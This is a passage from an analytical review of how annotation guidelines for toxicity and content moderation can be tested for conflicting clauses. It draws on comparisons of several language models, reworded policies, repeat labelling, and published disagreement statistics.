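The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the models have no cited rule in common. (With natural logarithms, the maximum is about 0.69.) For a policy with only two rules, the divergence is 0.08 if one model cites them two to one and the other cites them one to two. If the ratios are five to one and one to five, it is 0.35.

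| Models compared | Posts | Rank correlation | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 | Same label | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 | Different labels | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 | Same label | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 | Different labels | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The models' citations clearly diverge when their labels do, but this is weak evidence of why they disagree. A model that has called a post rude will quote the definition of "rude", and a model that has cleared the post will quote something else, even if one of them has made a mistake. Far fewer posts received different labels than matching ones, so chance alone would also raise the divergence for those posts. The rank correlation, in turn, may overstate how similar the models' citations are. Neither Gemma 4 nor Qwen 3.5 cited 71 of the rules (40.1 per cent), and if the calculation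 included those rules, they were tied at the bottom of both rankings, which makes the orders look more alike.

The rules each model cited are more useful. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen 3.5 did not, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of "rude" and Qwen 3.5 more often cited the exceptions to it. A conflict between a rule and its exceptions would produce this pattern. On sexual images, Gemma 4 tended to cite the rules for suggestive photographs or drawings, while Qwen 3.5 cited the rule for pornography. Overlapping categories would produce this second pattern.

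### Four disputed posts

The published examples show that citations can identify the clauses behind a disagreement without establishing its cause. One post is full of crude insults against a politician, much like the comment about the transport minister. Gemma 4 called it rude, citing the ban on disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose". Qwen 3.5 cleared it, citing the exception for harsh but substantive criticism. The policy states that such criticism "should not be labeled", so the exception prevails, which resolves what looks like C against D. The models seem to have differed over whether the insults amounted to substantive criticism, which is a question about a vague term.

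Qwen 3.5 also cited an exception for crude language used as a figure of speech. The policy limits this exception to language that is not "directed as an attack against a specific person or group", and the post plainly attacked a specific person. The quotation printed for Qwen 3.5 omits that condition. Either the model left it out or somebody shortened the quotation for publication. If the model left it out, a team counting its citations would record a dispute over an exception that doesn't apply.

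Two other posts come closer to a conflict between clauses. One recommends punching Nazis. Gemma 4 called it a threat because the policy forbids promoting violence, while Qwen 3.5 cleared it because the policy allows vigorous and provocative political debate. In the other, the writer wants to "kill" the government "with fire". This time Gemma 4 cleared the post, citing the allowance for debate, and Qwen 3.5 called it a threat, citing the ban on violence. The detailed rules list the allowance under the label for intolerance and don't specify whether it also limits the label for threats. The policy therefore leaves room for both answers, and on these two posts neither model consistently put one clause ahead of the other.

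In a fourth example, two prohibitions could apply to a vulgar post about Christ, but the models were allowed only one label. Gemma 4 chose "intolerance" because the post attacked a religion, and Qwen 3.5 chose "rude" because of the language.

Two of the researchers independently judged the disagreements between Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. For each, they chose which model had made the better decision and, separately, which had better supported its decision with the policy. They could also answer "both" or "neither". Their agreement was low (κ = 0.27 for decisions and 0.25 for support). When Gemma 4 had labelled a post sexually suggestive and Qwen 3.5 had labelled it pornographic, they preferred Gemma 4's decision in 89 per cent of cases. On posts that one model labelled rude and the other cleared, the researchers agreed on which answer was better supported in 60 per cent of cases, but on which decision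 was better in only 40 per cent.

The κ is too low for these judgements to establish which rule should have taken precedence. It doesn't mean that the researchers were careless. Human labels for the whole benchmark had a κ of 0.81, and this exercise kept only the posts on which the models had disagreed.

### Whether a cited rule was the real reason

Majumdar and colleagues asked for citations only after the model had chosen its label, so their procedure is open to the same objection as the form for antisemitic tweets. The prompt also told the model to leave out any alternatives it had considered. If a model had weighed the definition of "rude" against an exception, it was supposed to mention only what justified its conclusion. Someone looking for conflicts between clauses needs to know the overruled clause as well.

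The results on the random posts give further reason to doubt that the cited rules always drove the decisions. About 95 per cent of each model's decisions to flag or clear a post stayed the same whether the prompt contained only the label definitions or the full policy. Nearly all of those posts are harmless, so this isn't strong evidence. Still, if a model reaches the same answer without a rule, it didn't need the rule. A better test is to reword or remove the cited rule and see whether the label changes.

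Uncited rules are also hard to interpret. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3 per cent of the 177 rules, and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5 per cent, but much of the policy concerns matters such as spam, impersonation and copyright, which had little to do with the available labels. A conflict involving one of those rules would not show up in this collection, however carefully the models cited their reasons.

The policy was partly the researchers' reconstruction, because Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow. For most of the labels on images, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet, write policy points from the documentation of Hive, the company whose classifier Bluesky uses. That documentation doesn't cover "rude", "intolerance" or "threat", which Bluesky's human moderators apply, so for these the researchers added phrases from Bluesky's transparency report. The exceptions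 that Qwen 3.5 cited when it cleared rude posts are in this last part of the policy. If they conflict with the definition of "rude", the fault is in the text the models received, and only Bluesky could check whether its moderators' instructions have the same fault.

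## Using language models to test a guideline before people label

The models that labelled Bluesky posts disagreed over a finished policy, but a team can run the same kind of comparison on a draft before paying anyone to label. A model suits this job partly because it has little background on the project. Experienced annotators may apply a decision from an earlier meeting without noticing that nobody wrote it down. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that independent annotators, and models even more so, depend on what the guideline specifies. Its example is a published guideline for labelling credit-claiming, on which independent coders reached an α of only about 0.43.

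OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (August 2023) describes an early version of the idea. Policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same examples from the written policy without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for the ambiguity in the policy and clarify the text. They repeat this until they are satisfied. OpenAI said the method cut policy development from months to hours. According to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, the company found GPT-4 less effective than experienced moderators but more effective than lightly trained ones.

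This method compares one model with one group of experts, so it can easily miss a conflict between clauses. If the experts and GPT-4 both give the ban on slurs priority over the exemption for quoted abuse, their labels match and the conflict stays in the guideline. Later versions of the method add either more models or more wordings.

### Several models, one guideline

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, describe the version of this test that uses more models. Both work for Cisco AI Defense. They write a separate guideline, which they call a "constitution", for each category of harm. The one for harassment runs to over 300 lines. It defines harassment as requiring a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, and includes a flowchart for checking these in order. It then gives worked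 examples and rulings on borderline cases.

Several models from different developers each read the whole guideline and label the same conversations. The team keeps the conversations that the models label differently. For each one, an AI agent traces the disagreement to a section of the guideline, describes the ambiguity and drafts an edit. A person accepts, changes or rejects the edit. The models then label the same conversations again so that the team can check whether the new wording resolves the disagreement without creating others.

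Suppose a team tried this on the small guideline with clauses A to D, and two models labelled the complaint about the bus shelter toxic, citing A, while a third labelled it not toxic, citing B. Within minutes, the team would have a disputed comment and the two clauses behind the dispute. But the models might all apply the same clause. If each were equally likely to apply A or B, three models would agree a quarter of the time and six about 3 per cent of the time. Agreement is probably more likely than that, because the models are trained on similar text. If each had an 80 per cent chance of applying A, three would agree 52 per cent of the time and six 26 per cent. Adding more comments about quoted slurs would not help much, because a model that applies A to one of them will probably apply it to the rest.

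People can find some conflicts by comparing documents, before they test a guideline with a model. Cisco's rules on harassment began as three documents: a public description, a workbook for human reviewers and a prompt inside the company's software. When Berlin and Swanda merged them, they found contradictions, for instance over whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. That contradiction is similar to the conflict between C and D.

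### Short definitions against long ones

To measure the effect of the long guidelines, Berlin and Swanda used WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. For each of three categories (harassment, non-violent crime and hate speech), they sampled 200 conversations that Cisco's existing system had flagged as suspect and 1,000 that it had not.

Six models labelled every conversation twice, once under Cisco's own paragraph-length definition and once under the long guideline. Four came from OpenAI (GPT-5.4, its smaller Mini and Nano versions, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b), one from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6) and one from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each gave two yes-or-no labels: "intent", for whether someone tries to cause or obtain harm, and "content", for whether harmful material appears in the conversation. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague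 and the assistant refuses, intent is yes and content is no.

The table shows how often each model disagreed with Opus 4.6 per 1,000 conversations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Category | Intent, short definition | Intent, long guideline | Content, short definition | Content, long guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Harassment | 11.5 ± 6.9 | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 5.1 ± 3.9 | 1.0 ± 0.4 |
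| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Non-violent crime | 6.2 ± 4.9 | 1.4 ± 2.2 | 4.8 ± 4.1 | 0.4 ± 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hate speech | 1.5 ± 0.4 | 0.4 ± 0.2 | 2.5 ± 2.2 | 1.7 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Harassment | 24.1 ± 9.7 | 1.0 ± 0.4 | 47.2 ± 12.9 | 1.5 ± 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Non-violent crime | 10.1 ± 6.2 | 1.6 ± 2.1 | 8.1 ± 6.0 | 1.5 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Hate speech | 2.7 ± 2.8 | 0.4 ± 0.2 | 12.1 ± 6.3 | 1.9 ± 2.1 |
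| GPT-5.4 Mini | Harassment | 22.9 ± 9.0 | 0.4 ± 0.3 | 42.2 ± 12.1 | 1.1 ± 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Non-violent crime | 7.2 ± 5.0 | 2.8 ± 3.0 | 6.8 ± 5.0 | 0.7 ± 0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Hate speech | 2.9 ± 2.3 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 4.1 ± 3.1 | 2.2 ± 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Harassment | 40.4 ± 12.3 | 5.9 ± 4.6 | 66.2 ± 16.0 | 6.8 ± 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Non-violent crime | 19.2 ± 9.1 | 5.1 ± 4.9 | 20.5 ± 8.1 | 5.1 ± 4.2 |
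| GPT-5.4 Nano | Hate speech | 5.6 ± 4.9 | 2.2 ± 2.2 | 8.1 ± 5.2 | 4.6 ± 4.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Harassment | 15.3 ± 7.4 | 2.8 ± 3.1 | 29.3 ± 10.0 | 1.9 ± 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Non-violent crime | 11.5 ± 6.1 | 1.8 ± 2.2 | 9.7 ± 6.1 | 2.9 ± 3.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Hate speech | 1.9 ± 0.4 | 0.9 ± 0.3 | 4.1 ± 3.2 | 2.4 ± 2.3 |

Disagreement fell in all thirty comparisons. The study's headline reduction of "up to 57×" is the largest of the thirty and comes from GPT-5.4 Mini on harassment intent, where the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.4. The median reduction is a little over fivefold. The 57× figure is also uncertain, because dividing by a number as small as 0.4 magnifies any error in it. The interval around that 0.4 runs from 0.1 to 0.7, which would put the ratio anywhere from 33 to 229. For hate speech, the intervals overlap in seven of the ten comparisons, so most of the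 individual reductions are uncertain, though they may still be real. Hate speech also had less disagreement to begin with.

These rates describe ordinary traffic, which contains little harassment. Berlin and Swanda deliberately sampled too many flagged conversations and then corrected for it, using a base rate of 0.88 per cent for harassment. On a straightforward reading of that correction, a disagreement on one of the 1,000 unflagged conversations adds about 1 to the rate, while a disagreement on one of the 200 flagged ones adds only 0.044. A rate of 0.4 therefore means about nine disagreements, all of them on flagged conversations. GPT-5.4's rate of 1.5 for harassment content would mean about 34 out of 200, or one flagged conversation in six. (A single unflagged disagreement could account for most of the 1.5, but its interval would then be much wider.)

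The long guideline seems to have nearly eliminated disagreement about harmless conversations, while the models still differed fairly often about suspicious ones. This fits Berlin and Swanda's explanation that the improvement came from explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target or hostility towards the AI itself. The improvement is valuable to an operator who worries about false alarms. But conflicts between clauses tend to occur in suspicious conversations, where the correction almost completely hides them.

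The harassment guideline also allows models to flag a conversation only if all the required elements are "unambiguously present". A stricter threshold can raise agreement simply because the models flag fewer conversations. Berlin and Swanda didn't test which parts of the guideline produced the gain, so we don't know how much of it came from this instruction.

### The 191 disagreements that remained

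Under the long guidelines, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still disagreed on 191 of 7,200 decisions across the three categories and two labels. That is about 27 per 1,000 in the sample as collected.

Berlin and Swanda read a random selection of the disagreements and judged most to be truly ambiguous. Typically, the models cited different provisions of the same guideline. In more than 20 of the disagreements, a rule about the presence of slurs conflicted with an exclusion for educational use. This is the closest published parallel to the conflict between A and B, and it remained even after the guideline's authors had repeatedly revised it to remove such problems.

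Other disagreements had different causes. More than 30 involved role-play personas directed at real people. At least 15 involved an assistant that abused its user, and the guideline did not say how the requirement for a target applied there, which seems to be a gap. The models also differed over how suspicious of the user they should be. Each guideline states a level of caution, such as "high" or "moderate", but, as with a vague term, two models could read the same level and still decide a borderline case differently.

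The published examples are less ambiguous than the general description. In one, a user quotes a slur from a song and asks whether it is normal to hear it in music. GPT-5.4 labelled the slur hateful content, while Opus 4.6 did not. Berlin and Swanda agree with Opus because the guideline excludes "reporting on hate speech incidents", though a song lyric is arguably not an incident. They also agree with Opus in three other examples, including one where a frustrated user directs an ableist slur at the assistant.

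They call only two of the six examples ambiguous. One user asked how people smoke methamphetamine. The guideline treats a question about how people pirate software as a request for information, but doesn't say whether that reasoning extends to a more serious subject. Another user wanted to build a botnet (a network of remotely controlled computers) on his own equipment "for learning" and make it as hard to detect as possible. Opus was the only one of the six models to accept the lawful purpose.

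If four of six representative disagreements have a correct answer, many of the 191 may be misreadings by one model rather than faults in the guidelines. Berlin and Swanda don't say how many disagreements they read, so nobody can calculate the proportion. They have also, understandably, kept the guidelines unpublished, because these contain descriptions of harmful behaviour and examples that people could misuse. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the slur rules really conflict or whether a sentence elsewhere in the document resolves the conflict. As with the citations in ModerationBench, the provision a model names also may not be what determined its label.

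### People and models with the same document

Four annotators used the full guidelines to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing AI safety. Berlin and Swanda also compared three of these annotators with three models, counting how often each group was not unanimous about intent.

| Category | Three people, splits per 1,000 | Three models, splits per 1,000 |
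|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

For harassment, the numbers of splits among people and among models differ by about two conversations out of 392. For non-violent crime, there are about 118 splits among people and 33 among models. Much of this gap probably comes from the guideline's rule that piracy is a covered crime. About 100 of the requests resembled "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?", and three of the four annotators did not flag them. Berlin and Swanda suggest that these annotators followed an intuition that piracy "isn't really crime".

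The comparison counted only three of the four annotators. The high total suggests that these three usually included the one who flagged piracy. If they always did, people split on only about 18 conversations unrelated to piracy, fewer than the models' 33. If the comparison had left her out, the other three would have always agreed about piracy and all been wrong under the guideline. The guideline's text was clear in either case, so the disagreement did not come from conflicting clauses, although conflicting clauses would have produced the same pattern of one person repeatedly dissenting.

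Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models. They found that annotators often chose the best category for a conversation instead of judging each category separately. For example, someone who filed a request under financial harm might leave non-violent crime unmarked. Annotators also reacted to alarming words without checking for the required elements, as when they flagged a bomb threat with no identifiable target. Berlin and Swanda attribute such errors to guidelines too long to keep in mind, though they acknowledge that better training would probably reduce some of them. A clearer form might also help.

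A panel of models can show whether readers who process every line of a 300-line guideline would reach the same answer. It can't predict what human annotators will remember of the guideline when they are tired, which the team also needs to know if people are going to do the labelling.

### The harassment guideline, before and after

Berlin and Swanda describe a guideline that improved. The first harassment guideline, from February 2025, excluded political criticism of public figures. It had an F₁ of 0.47 out of 1 on HarmBench. Of its 26 misses, 17 were requests to invent defamatory material about named politicians, and six were requests with generic targets, such as one about bullying a child. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment.

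A later version raised F₁ to 0.65. Judging from the error rates, people had labelled about 40 conversations as harassment. The model caught 14 of them with the first version of the guideline, with six false alarms, and 21 with the later one, with four false alarms. This is a real gain, but it rests on few conversations, and the model still missed nearly half of the harassment.

The changes were narrow. One excluded quoted threats from harmful content if the user is reporting or moderating them, which gives quotation precedence much as B would need precedence over A. Another classified a user's request to polish a threat they supply as showing harmful intent. According to Berlin and Swanda, the changes came from disagreements among models on other data, and a person approved each one. None of the four changes they describe mentions politicians, who accounted for most of the original misses.

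A panel of models may be bad at catching problems like the one with defamation of politicians. If a guideline plainly excludes political criticism, and every model applies the exclusion to invented scandals, the models agree and the test doesn't reveal the problem. In this case the human labels exposed it. For piracy, however, Berlin and Swanda treated the human labels as mistakes and the guideline as correct. Both decisions are defensible, but each depended on someone's view of what the category should cover, which can't be determined by measuring agreement.

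### One model, two wordings

Palla and colleagues found in their playlist experiment that labels were sensitive to phrasing. This is a nuisance for anyone running a classifier, but it can also help test a guideline. If a harmless rewording changes a label, the phrase that was reworded may be unclear.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, turned this into a procedure that they call "binocular labelling". CoPE is a small language model that labels text under whatever policy it receives. To train it, they gave it the same texts with opposite labels under different policies, so that it had to read the policy to get the answer right. This only works if each policy determines its labels, since a model could otherwise do well by guessing what people usually find offensive. They therefore refined each policy as follows:

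1. Write the policy. This is the main version.
2. Ask a language model, Claude 3 Opus, to change the wording as much as possible while keeping the meaning, format and length. Correct the result lightly by hand.
3. Have SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, label a set of texts under the reworded version.
4. Have SafetyKit label the same texts under the main version.
5. Set aside the texts whose labels match. Read the others, and for each one keep the label that follows the main version more faithfully.
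6. Use these cases, and SafetyKit's explanations of its labels, to clarify the main version. Then return to step 2.

The process stops when F₁ between the two sets of labels is above 0.9. People then correct the remaining discrepancies. The method saves reviewers a lot of reading because they look only at texts whose labels change.

For two sets of toxicity labels, F₁ is

F₁ = 2 × (texts toxic under both versions) / (texts toxic under the main version + texts toxic under the reworded version)

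In the running example of a thousand comments, suppose a rewording flips the label of all sixty comments that quote a slur and changes nothing else. If 260 comments are toxic under one version and 200 under the other, F₁ is 400/460, or 0.87, and the team carries on. Suppose instead that the rewording flips all forty comments that insult an official while criticising him, and that the quoted slurs are toxic under both versions. The totals are then 300 and 260, F₁ is 520/560, or 0.93, and the team stops. Reviewers would still see those forty comments and could correct their labels, but the policy would go into use with the conflict between C and D unresolved, even though the rewording had flipped the label of every comment affected by it.

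The procedure can also miss a conflict. A faithful rewording of the small guideline still bans slurs and exempts quotation, with no rule for which takes priority. If GPT-4 always puts the ban first, both versions produce the same labels. Binocular labelling is therefore better at finding phrases that are sensitive to rewording than at finding conflicts that the model always resolves the same way. A panel of models is more likely to find these conflicts, provided that the models resolve them differently.

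The opposite error occurs when the rewording accidentally changes the rule. Clause B exempts a comment that quotes abuse "in order to report or condemn it". Rewriting this as "repeats abuse while criticising it" would drop neutral reporting, so a comment that simply records what a defendant shouted in court would lose its exemption. The changed label would then reveal a fault in the rewrite rather than in the guideline. Chakrabarti and colleagues guard against this by checking disputed labels against the main version. A team could also run the main version twice, a control the published steps don't include, since a model can label a borderline comment differently even when the wording stays the same.

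Chakrabarti and colleagues call a policy suitable if people applying it reach an F₁ of at least 0.9 with each other. The stopping rule, however, measures how well one automated system agrees with itself, and people may not agree to the same degree. They report good results for the finished model, such as an F₁ of 0.91 on hate speech, though only 0.73 on harassment. Those scores reflect both the labels and the training, so they don't show how much the rewording contributed.

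CoPE's two lead researchers work for Zentropi, a company that offers policy-based labelling, and SafetyKit and OpenAI supported the project in kind. One of the two, Dave Willner, also appears in the acknowledgements of OpenAI's 2023 post. Cisco sells AI security products that depend on such labelling. The firms chose the categories, the policies and the measures of success, so independent evidence is especially valuable. Their commercial interests don't make the results wrong, and CoPE's developers have released their model for others to test.

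### What agreement between models can prove

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each. Thirteen models and the three researchers labelled the texts under identical guidelines, without discussing hard cases. About 8 or 9 per cent of model pairs disagreed on texts where the three people were unanimous, compared with 26 or 27 per cent where the people split. So models tend to disagree more often on texts that divide people, though most pairs still agreed on those.

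Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote one guideline with clearer definitions, more explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from an α of about 0.27 to 0.64. Some improvement was likely anyway, because they had developed the new guideline themselves and were labelling the same texts again. But several models' labels also agreed much better with theirs, reaching between 0.54 and 0.64, and the models retained nothing from the first attempt. This is good evidence that the old guideline had caused part of the disagreement.

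Two of the weaker models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse under the clearer guideline. Cisco found the same problem with GPT-5.4 Nano. When Nano and Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether to flag a conversation, Nano was the one that flagged it 93 per cent of the time, and Berlin and Swanda found that it matched harmful keywords without applying the exclusions that followed. A team that put Nano on its panel would spend much of its time investigating clauses that were already clear. Nakamura and colleagues recommend trying the models on a small sample first and excluding any that agree with people much less than people agree with each other.

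The opposite risk with strong models is that they share the same tendencies. Berlin and Swanda warn against relying on models from one family for this reason, but their figures give the concern only limited support. Under the long guidelines, GPT-5.4 was no closer to Mini, a model from the same family, than to Opus or Gemini in five of the six combinations of category and label. The exception was hateful content, where GPT-5.4 had 0.8 disagreements per 1,000 with Mini, compared with 1.9 with Opus and 2.7 with Gemini. However, this comparison can't detect a tendency common to all three developers' models, such as always treating a slur as decisive.

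When models disagree because of a real fault in the guideline, the fault may be a vague clause rather than a conflict between clauses. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic published for its model Claude. Five open models judged whether answers in 1,000 WildChat conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The models saw one rule at a time, so conflicts between rules cannot have caused this disagreement. The rules were vague, and one, for example, required an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which would be hard to apply to a recipe.

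The same study shows how a revision can buy agreement by changing a rule. He, Nadeem and colleagues had one model judge conversations under 12 ways of reading a rule, taken from legal interpretation, such as narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. They measured the split among the 12 answers by its entropy,

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of readings under which the answer complied. *H* is 0 if all 12 agree and 1 if they split evenly. Other models then searched for rewordings that lowered it. For a rule that answers must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, the average fell from 0.265 to 0.027 when the rule became that answers must "not promote or condone" them. (In one passage the paper describes this change the other way round.)

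The new rule is much easier to apply, but it differs from the old one. A pancake recipe neither promotes nor discourages torture, so it clearly passes the new version and arguably fails the old one. Seven people checked the revisions, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in the ones the researchers selected. The paper acknowledges that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

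Models cannot recover that intention from their own disagreements. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six models from different developers label what tutors said in mathematics lessons, using an early guideline with 30 possible labels. Accuracy against expert labels went from 53.4 to 53.1 per cent when another model rewrote the guideline from the disputed cases alone. It reached 64.9 per cent when the rewrite also drew on two experts' labels and explanations for 120 disputed cases.

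## Telling a clause conflict from mistakes, unclear text and differing values

A team may know which comments are disputed and which clauses annotators cite for them, but not why the annotators disagree. If ten annotators split six to four over a quoted slur, they may rank clauses A and B differently, or some of them may have forgotten clause B, misread the comment or acted on a conviction about slurs. Toxicity labelling shares a difficulty that *From Disagreement to Understanding* notes in its own field, which has no established method for separating disagreement over ambiguous text from disagreement caused by incomplete guidelines or annotators' behaviour.

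### Sorting the causes

The cause matters because it determines the remedy. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects and reviewed 132 publications. They distinguish five sources of trouble:

- Error: the annotator didn't follow the instructions.
- Ambiguity: the instructions don't contain enough information to determine the label.
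- Impossibility: the item itself doesn't contain enough information.
- Subjectivity: the label depends on the annotator's values, beliefs or assumptions.
- Identity: the wrong kind of annotator did the work, such as an AI model in a project that wanted human preferences.

Retraining annotators may reduce errors, but it doesn't resolve ambiguity. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others, which found that managers often treat all low agreement as error, reject the annotators' work and refuse to pay for it. If the instructions caused the disagreement, the next group of annotators will disagree in the same way.

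A clause conflict belongs under ambiguity in this scheme, although the instructions give too many answers rather than too few. Xu and Jurgens (2026) would count it as a task factor, like the design of the form and the set of labels. Their other two groups are data factors, such as ambiguous wording, and annotator factors, such as values and fatigue. In *Beyond Consensus*, their survey of more than 110 works, they found that methods for learning from disagreement mostly represent the annotators and rarely the task. They also separate systematic variation from random variation, because a model can learn only the first. An annotator's private rule about which clause takes precedence is systematic, so a model that predicts each annotator's labels would learn it, and the model's developers could easily mistake the rule for the annotator's perspective.

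The main causes of disagreement should leave different traces, which the table lists. Researchers have tested only some of these expectations.

| Cause | Does the annotator repeat the label later? | Where do the splits fall? | Does more context help? | Does a precedence rule help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually not | Anywhere, with different dissenters each time | No | No |
| Overlooked clause | Yes | Where that clause applies, with the same dissenters | No | Yes, because it mentions the clause |
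| Vague term | Often, but less so in borderline cases | Near the edge of the term's meaning | Sometimes | Only if it makes the term irrelevant |
| Unclear comment | Sometimes | On comments that people can read in two ways | Yes | Rarely |
| Clause conflict | Yes, if the annotator has a private precedence | Only where both clauses apply | No | Yes |
| Differing values | Yes | On divisive subjects, under many clauses | Rarely | Yes, if annotators set their values aside |

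No single column identifies a clause conflict, so a team has to combine several checks. An overlooked clause has the same answers as a clause conflict in three of the four columns, and the answers for differing values are also similar.

### Asking the same person twice

The easiest check is to give annotators some of the same comments again. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a grid that combines the result with ordinary agreement between annotators.

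| | Annotators disagree with each other | Annotators agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator repeats her own label | Differing views on a subjective item | A straightforward item and good data |
| Annotators change their own labels | An ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work | Systematic errors, or a change in values |

The logic of the left-hand column is easy to show with two labels. Suppose every annotator is unsure about a comment and calls it toxic with the same probability *p*. Two different annotators then agree with probability

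*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

and so does one annotator with herself, since her second answer is just another toss of the same coin. At *p* = 0.6, both figures are 52 per cent. If people agree with themselves much more often than with each other, they must differ in some stable way.

The grid classes that stable difference as a difference of view, so, like Gordon and colleagues' correction for slips, it doesn't separate a settled opinion from an annotator's own choice about which clause takes precedence. The annotators who split over quoted slurs would fall in the same cell as people with differing views, because each always gives the same label on a repeat but only 47 per cent of pairs agree.

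Abercrombie and colleagues tested the grid on four labelling tasks, including offensive language. From each of four existing collections, they chose 50 items that had divided the original annotators, and had crowd workers label them twice, two weeks apart. Sixteen workers finished all the labelling. On the offensive-language items, they agreed with each other 68.3 per cent of the time and with their own earlier labels only 74.4 per cent of the time. Across all four tasks, the figures were 66.7 and 74.2 per cent.

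People contradicted themselves on about a quarter of these items. If each person has a usual answer and departs from it at random, the formula that Gordon and colleagues used for toxicity labels gives a slip rate of about 15 per cent. That is far above the 2 per cent in the running example, although these items were unusually hard. These results also limit what a team can expect from the repeat test. Annotators who each have a firm private rule about which clause takes precedence should agree with themselves much more often than with others, but the gap here was about six points. Many annotators facing a hard item may not have a settled rule.

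The experiment didn't validate the grid even for its original purpose. Two researchers read the instructions and the items and classed each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. These classes did not explain the agreement figures (p = 0.26). The two researchers also often disagreed with each other, with a κ of 0.26 for offensive language and 0.02 for deciding whether a word refers to something. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small and that larger ones might give different results.

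Harvey and colleagues nevertheless recommend repeat labelling to distinguish ambiguity from subjectivity. When clauses conflict, this could lead a team to mistake a fault in the instructions for subjectivity. The mistake would do little harm if the team followed Harvey and colleagues' scheme, since they suggest the same remedies for both (better instructions or a better set of labels). It would do more harm if the team took subjectivity as a reason to leave the guideline unchanged.

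Few teams make this check. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported it. A researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues said of checking one's own earlier work, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

### Reasons inferred from the text

Another approach is to read the disputed comments and judge why people disagreed. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) did this in *Why Don't You Do It Right?* for tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter movement. Five crowd workers had labelled each tweet offensive or not. A linguist then assigned reasons for the disagreement, and a second linguist checked 200 of the tweets (κ = 0.59).

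| Main reason | Tweets split three to two | Tweets split four to one |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 996 | 703 |
| Ambiguity | 302 | 201 |
| Missing information | 218 | 142 |
| Sloppy annotation | 2 | 10 |

Subjectivity accounts for about two-thirds of the tweets in each column. Sandri and colleagues mention poorly described guidelines in their introduction as a cause of disagreement, but their scheme has no category for a faulty guideline, so any disagreement it caused had to go in another category. They list reported speech under ambiguity, because a reader may take a quotation for the writer's own words, and swearing under subjectivity. A linguist using these categories would probably file the bus-shelter complaint under ambiguity or subjectivity, even if every annotator had understood it and was stuck between two clauses.

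The linguists also couldn't question the original annotators. They inferred personal bias partly from the subject, on the reasonable assumption that people disagree about divisive topics because of their beliefs. Their finding of almost no sloppy annotation is harder to accept. Sandri and colleagues credit the strict quality control on the original collection. However, Abercrombie and colleagues used offensive-language items from the same collection and found that people contradicted themselves a quarter of the time. The second study used different annotators, and a changed answer isn't always due to carelessness. Still, annotators can also make slips on tweets about divisive subjects, and someone who sees only the tweet and the split in labels will tend to attribute the disagreement to the subject.

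About 40 per cent of the tweets received more than one reason for disagreement, most often subjectivity together with missing information. A split may therefore have no single cause.

### The bill from a tea house

Guidelines can also appear free of conflict when they aren't. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* concluded that its guidelines were not at fault because five-way splits were rare (about 1 per cent of items), but a conflict between two clauses could never produce a five-way split. The published figures weaken the argument further.

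Three of the project's seven tasks offered only two or three labels, so five annotators could not give five different answers, however bad the instructions were. One of these tasks, which asked whether a product in a picture was identifiable, still had 1.1 per cent of its items in the column for no agreement. With three labels, those items must be ties, in which two annotators chose one label, two chose another and one chose the third. The column's average of 1 per cent therefore includes ties as well as any five-way splits.

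In the tasks with more labels, the low figure rules out guessing among all the labels. Five people guessing among 15 equally likely labels would all choose different ones 47 per cent of the time, and with 31 labels they would do so 71 per cent of the time.

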